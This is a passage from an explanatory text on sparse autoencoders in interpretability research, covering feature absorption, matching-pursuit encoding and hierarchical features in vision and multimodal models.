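The second dictionary has fewer active features and a lower sparsity penalty, so training favours it, even though its "dog" feature does not activate on poodles. In the earlier example of fragments, the prediction error was the same for whole and split motifs, but here the faulty arrangement has the lower loss.

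Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, demonstrated absorption in a simulation with four features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only together with another. They then found absorption in every autoencoder they tested on language models, including hundreds that other researchers had released. For example, one feature seemed to detect words that start with S but did not respond to "short", which had its own feature.

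A review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries. These measurements cover only the first letters of words. *C²R* (2026) reduces absorption and overlap between features by penalizing inconsistency across samples, but its tests also use language models. None of these studies measures absorption in a trained image network. The simulation suggests it could occur there too, because image categories also form hierarchies.

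### Choosing features one after another

Matching pursuit, a relative of the greedy method in SEISM, offers a possible remedy. A standard sparse autoencoder calculates all its feature strengths at once. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, instead choose features in turn for each input. If *r* is the part of the input that remains unexplained and every feature direction has length 1, each step is

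$$j=\arg\max_i\, d_i^\top r,\qquad z=d_j^\top r,\qquad r\leftarrow r-z\,d_j$$

The step finds the feature $d_j$ that best matches *r*, measures its strength and subtracts it from *r*. Afterwards $d_j^\top r=0$, so the next step cannot select an exact copy of $d_j$. SEISM's projection also rules out exact copies.

But SEISM adds its filters to the network one at a time, whereas this autoencoder trains its whole dictionary jointly and chooses features one at a time only when encoding an input. This prevents it from choosing two copies of a feature in a row for the same input, but the dictionary can still contain both copies, and the autoencoder can use them for different inputs.

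On handwritten digits, Costa and colleagues found that the features in the matching-pursuit dictionary overlapped more than those in standard dictionaries, but the features used for any one digit overlapped less. The method tended to select a feature that resembled a whole digit first and then add pen strokes. A companion paper, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), reports the same pattern of overlap in large vision models. Someone who browses the whole dictionary may therefore see more near-copies than in a standard one.

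*From Flat to Hierarchical* also tests absorption, using 20 simulated features, 11 of them general. Three of the general features had three specific features each. Two standard autoencoders absorbed general features into specific ones. A design intended to preserve hierarchies avoided this but distorted the relations between specific features of the same kind. Matching pursuit recovered both levels, as long as features on the same level did not overlap too much.

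Matching pursuit does not rule out absorption. If the dictionary contained the combined direction for poodles, the algorithm would select it in one step and never activate "dog". The simulated result is encouraging, but the tests on real vision models did not measure absorption. In four of these models, matching pursuit reconstructed activations more accurately than standard autoencoders with the same number of active features.

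Matching pursuit also reduced one kind of duplication in models that process both images and text. Standard autoencoders often learned separate features for photographs and captions, while matching pursuit found more features that responded to both. The paper suggests that once the first features have explained what is specific to photographs or captions, the remainder is mostly what the two share.
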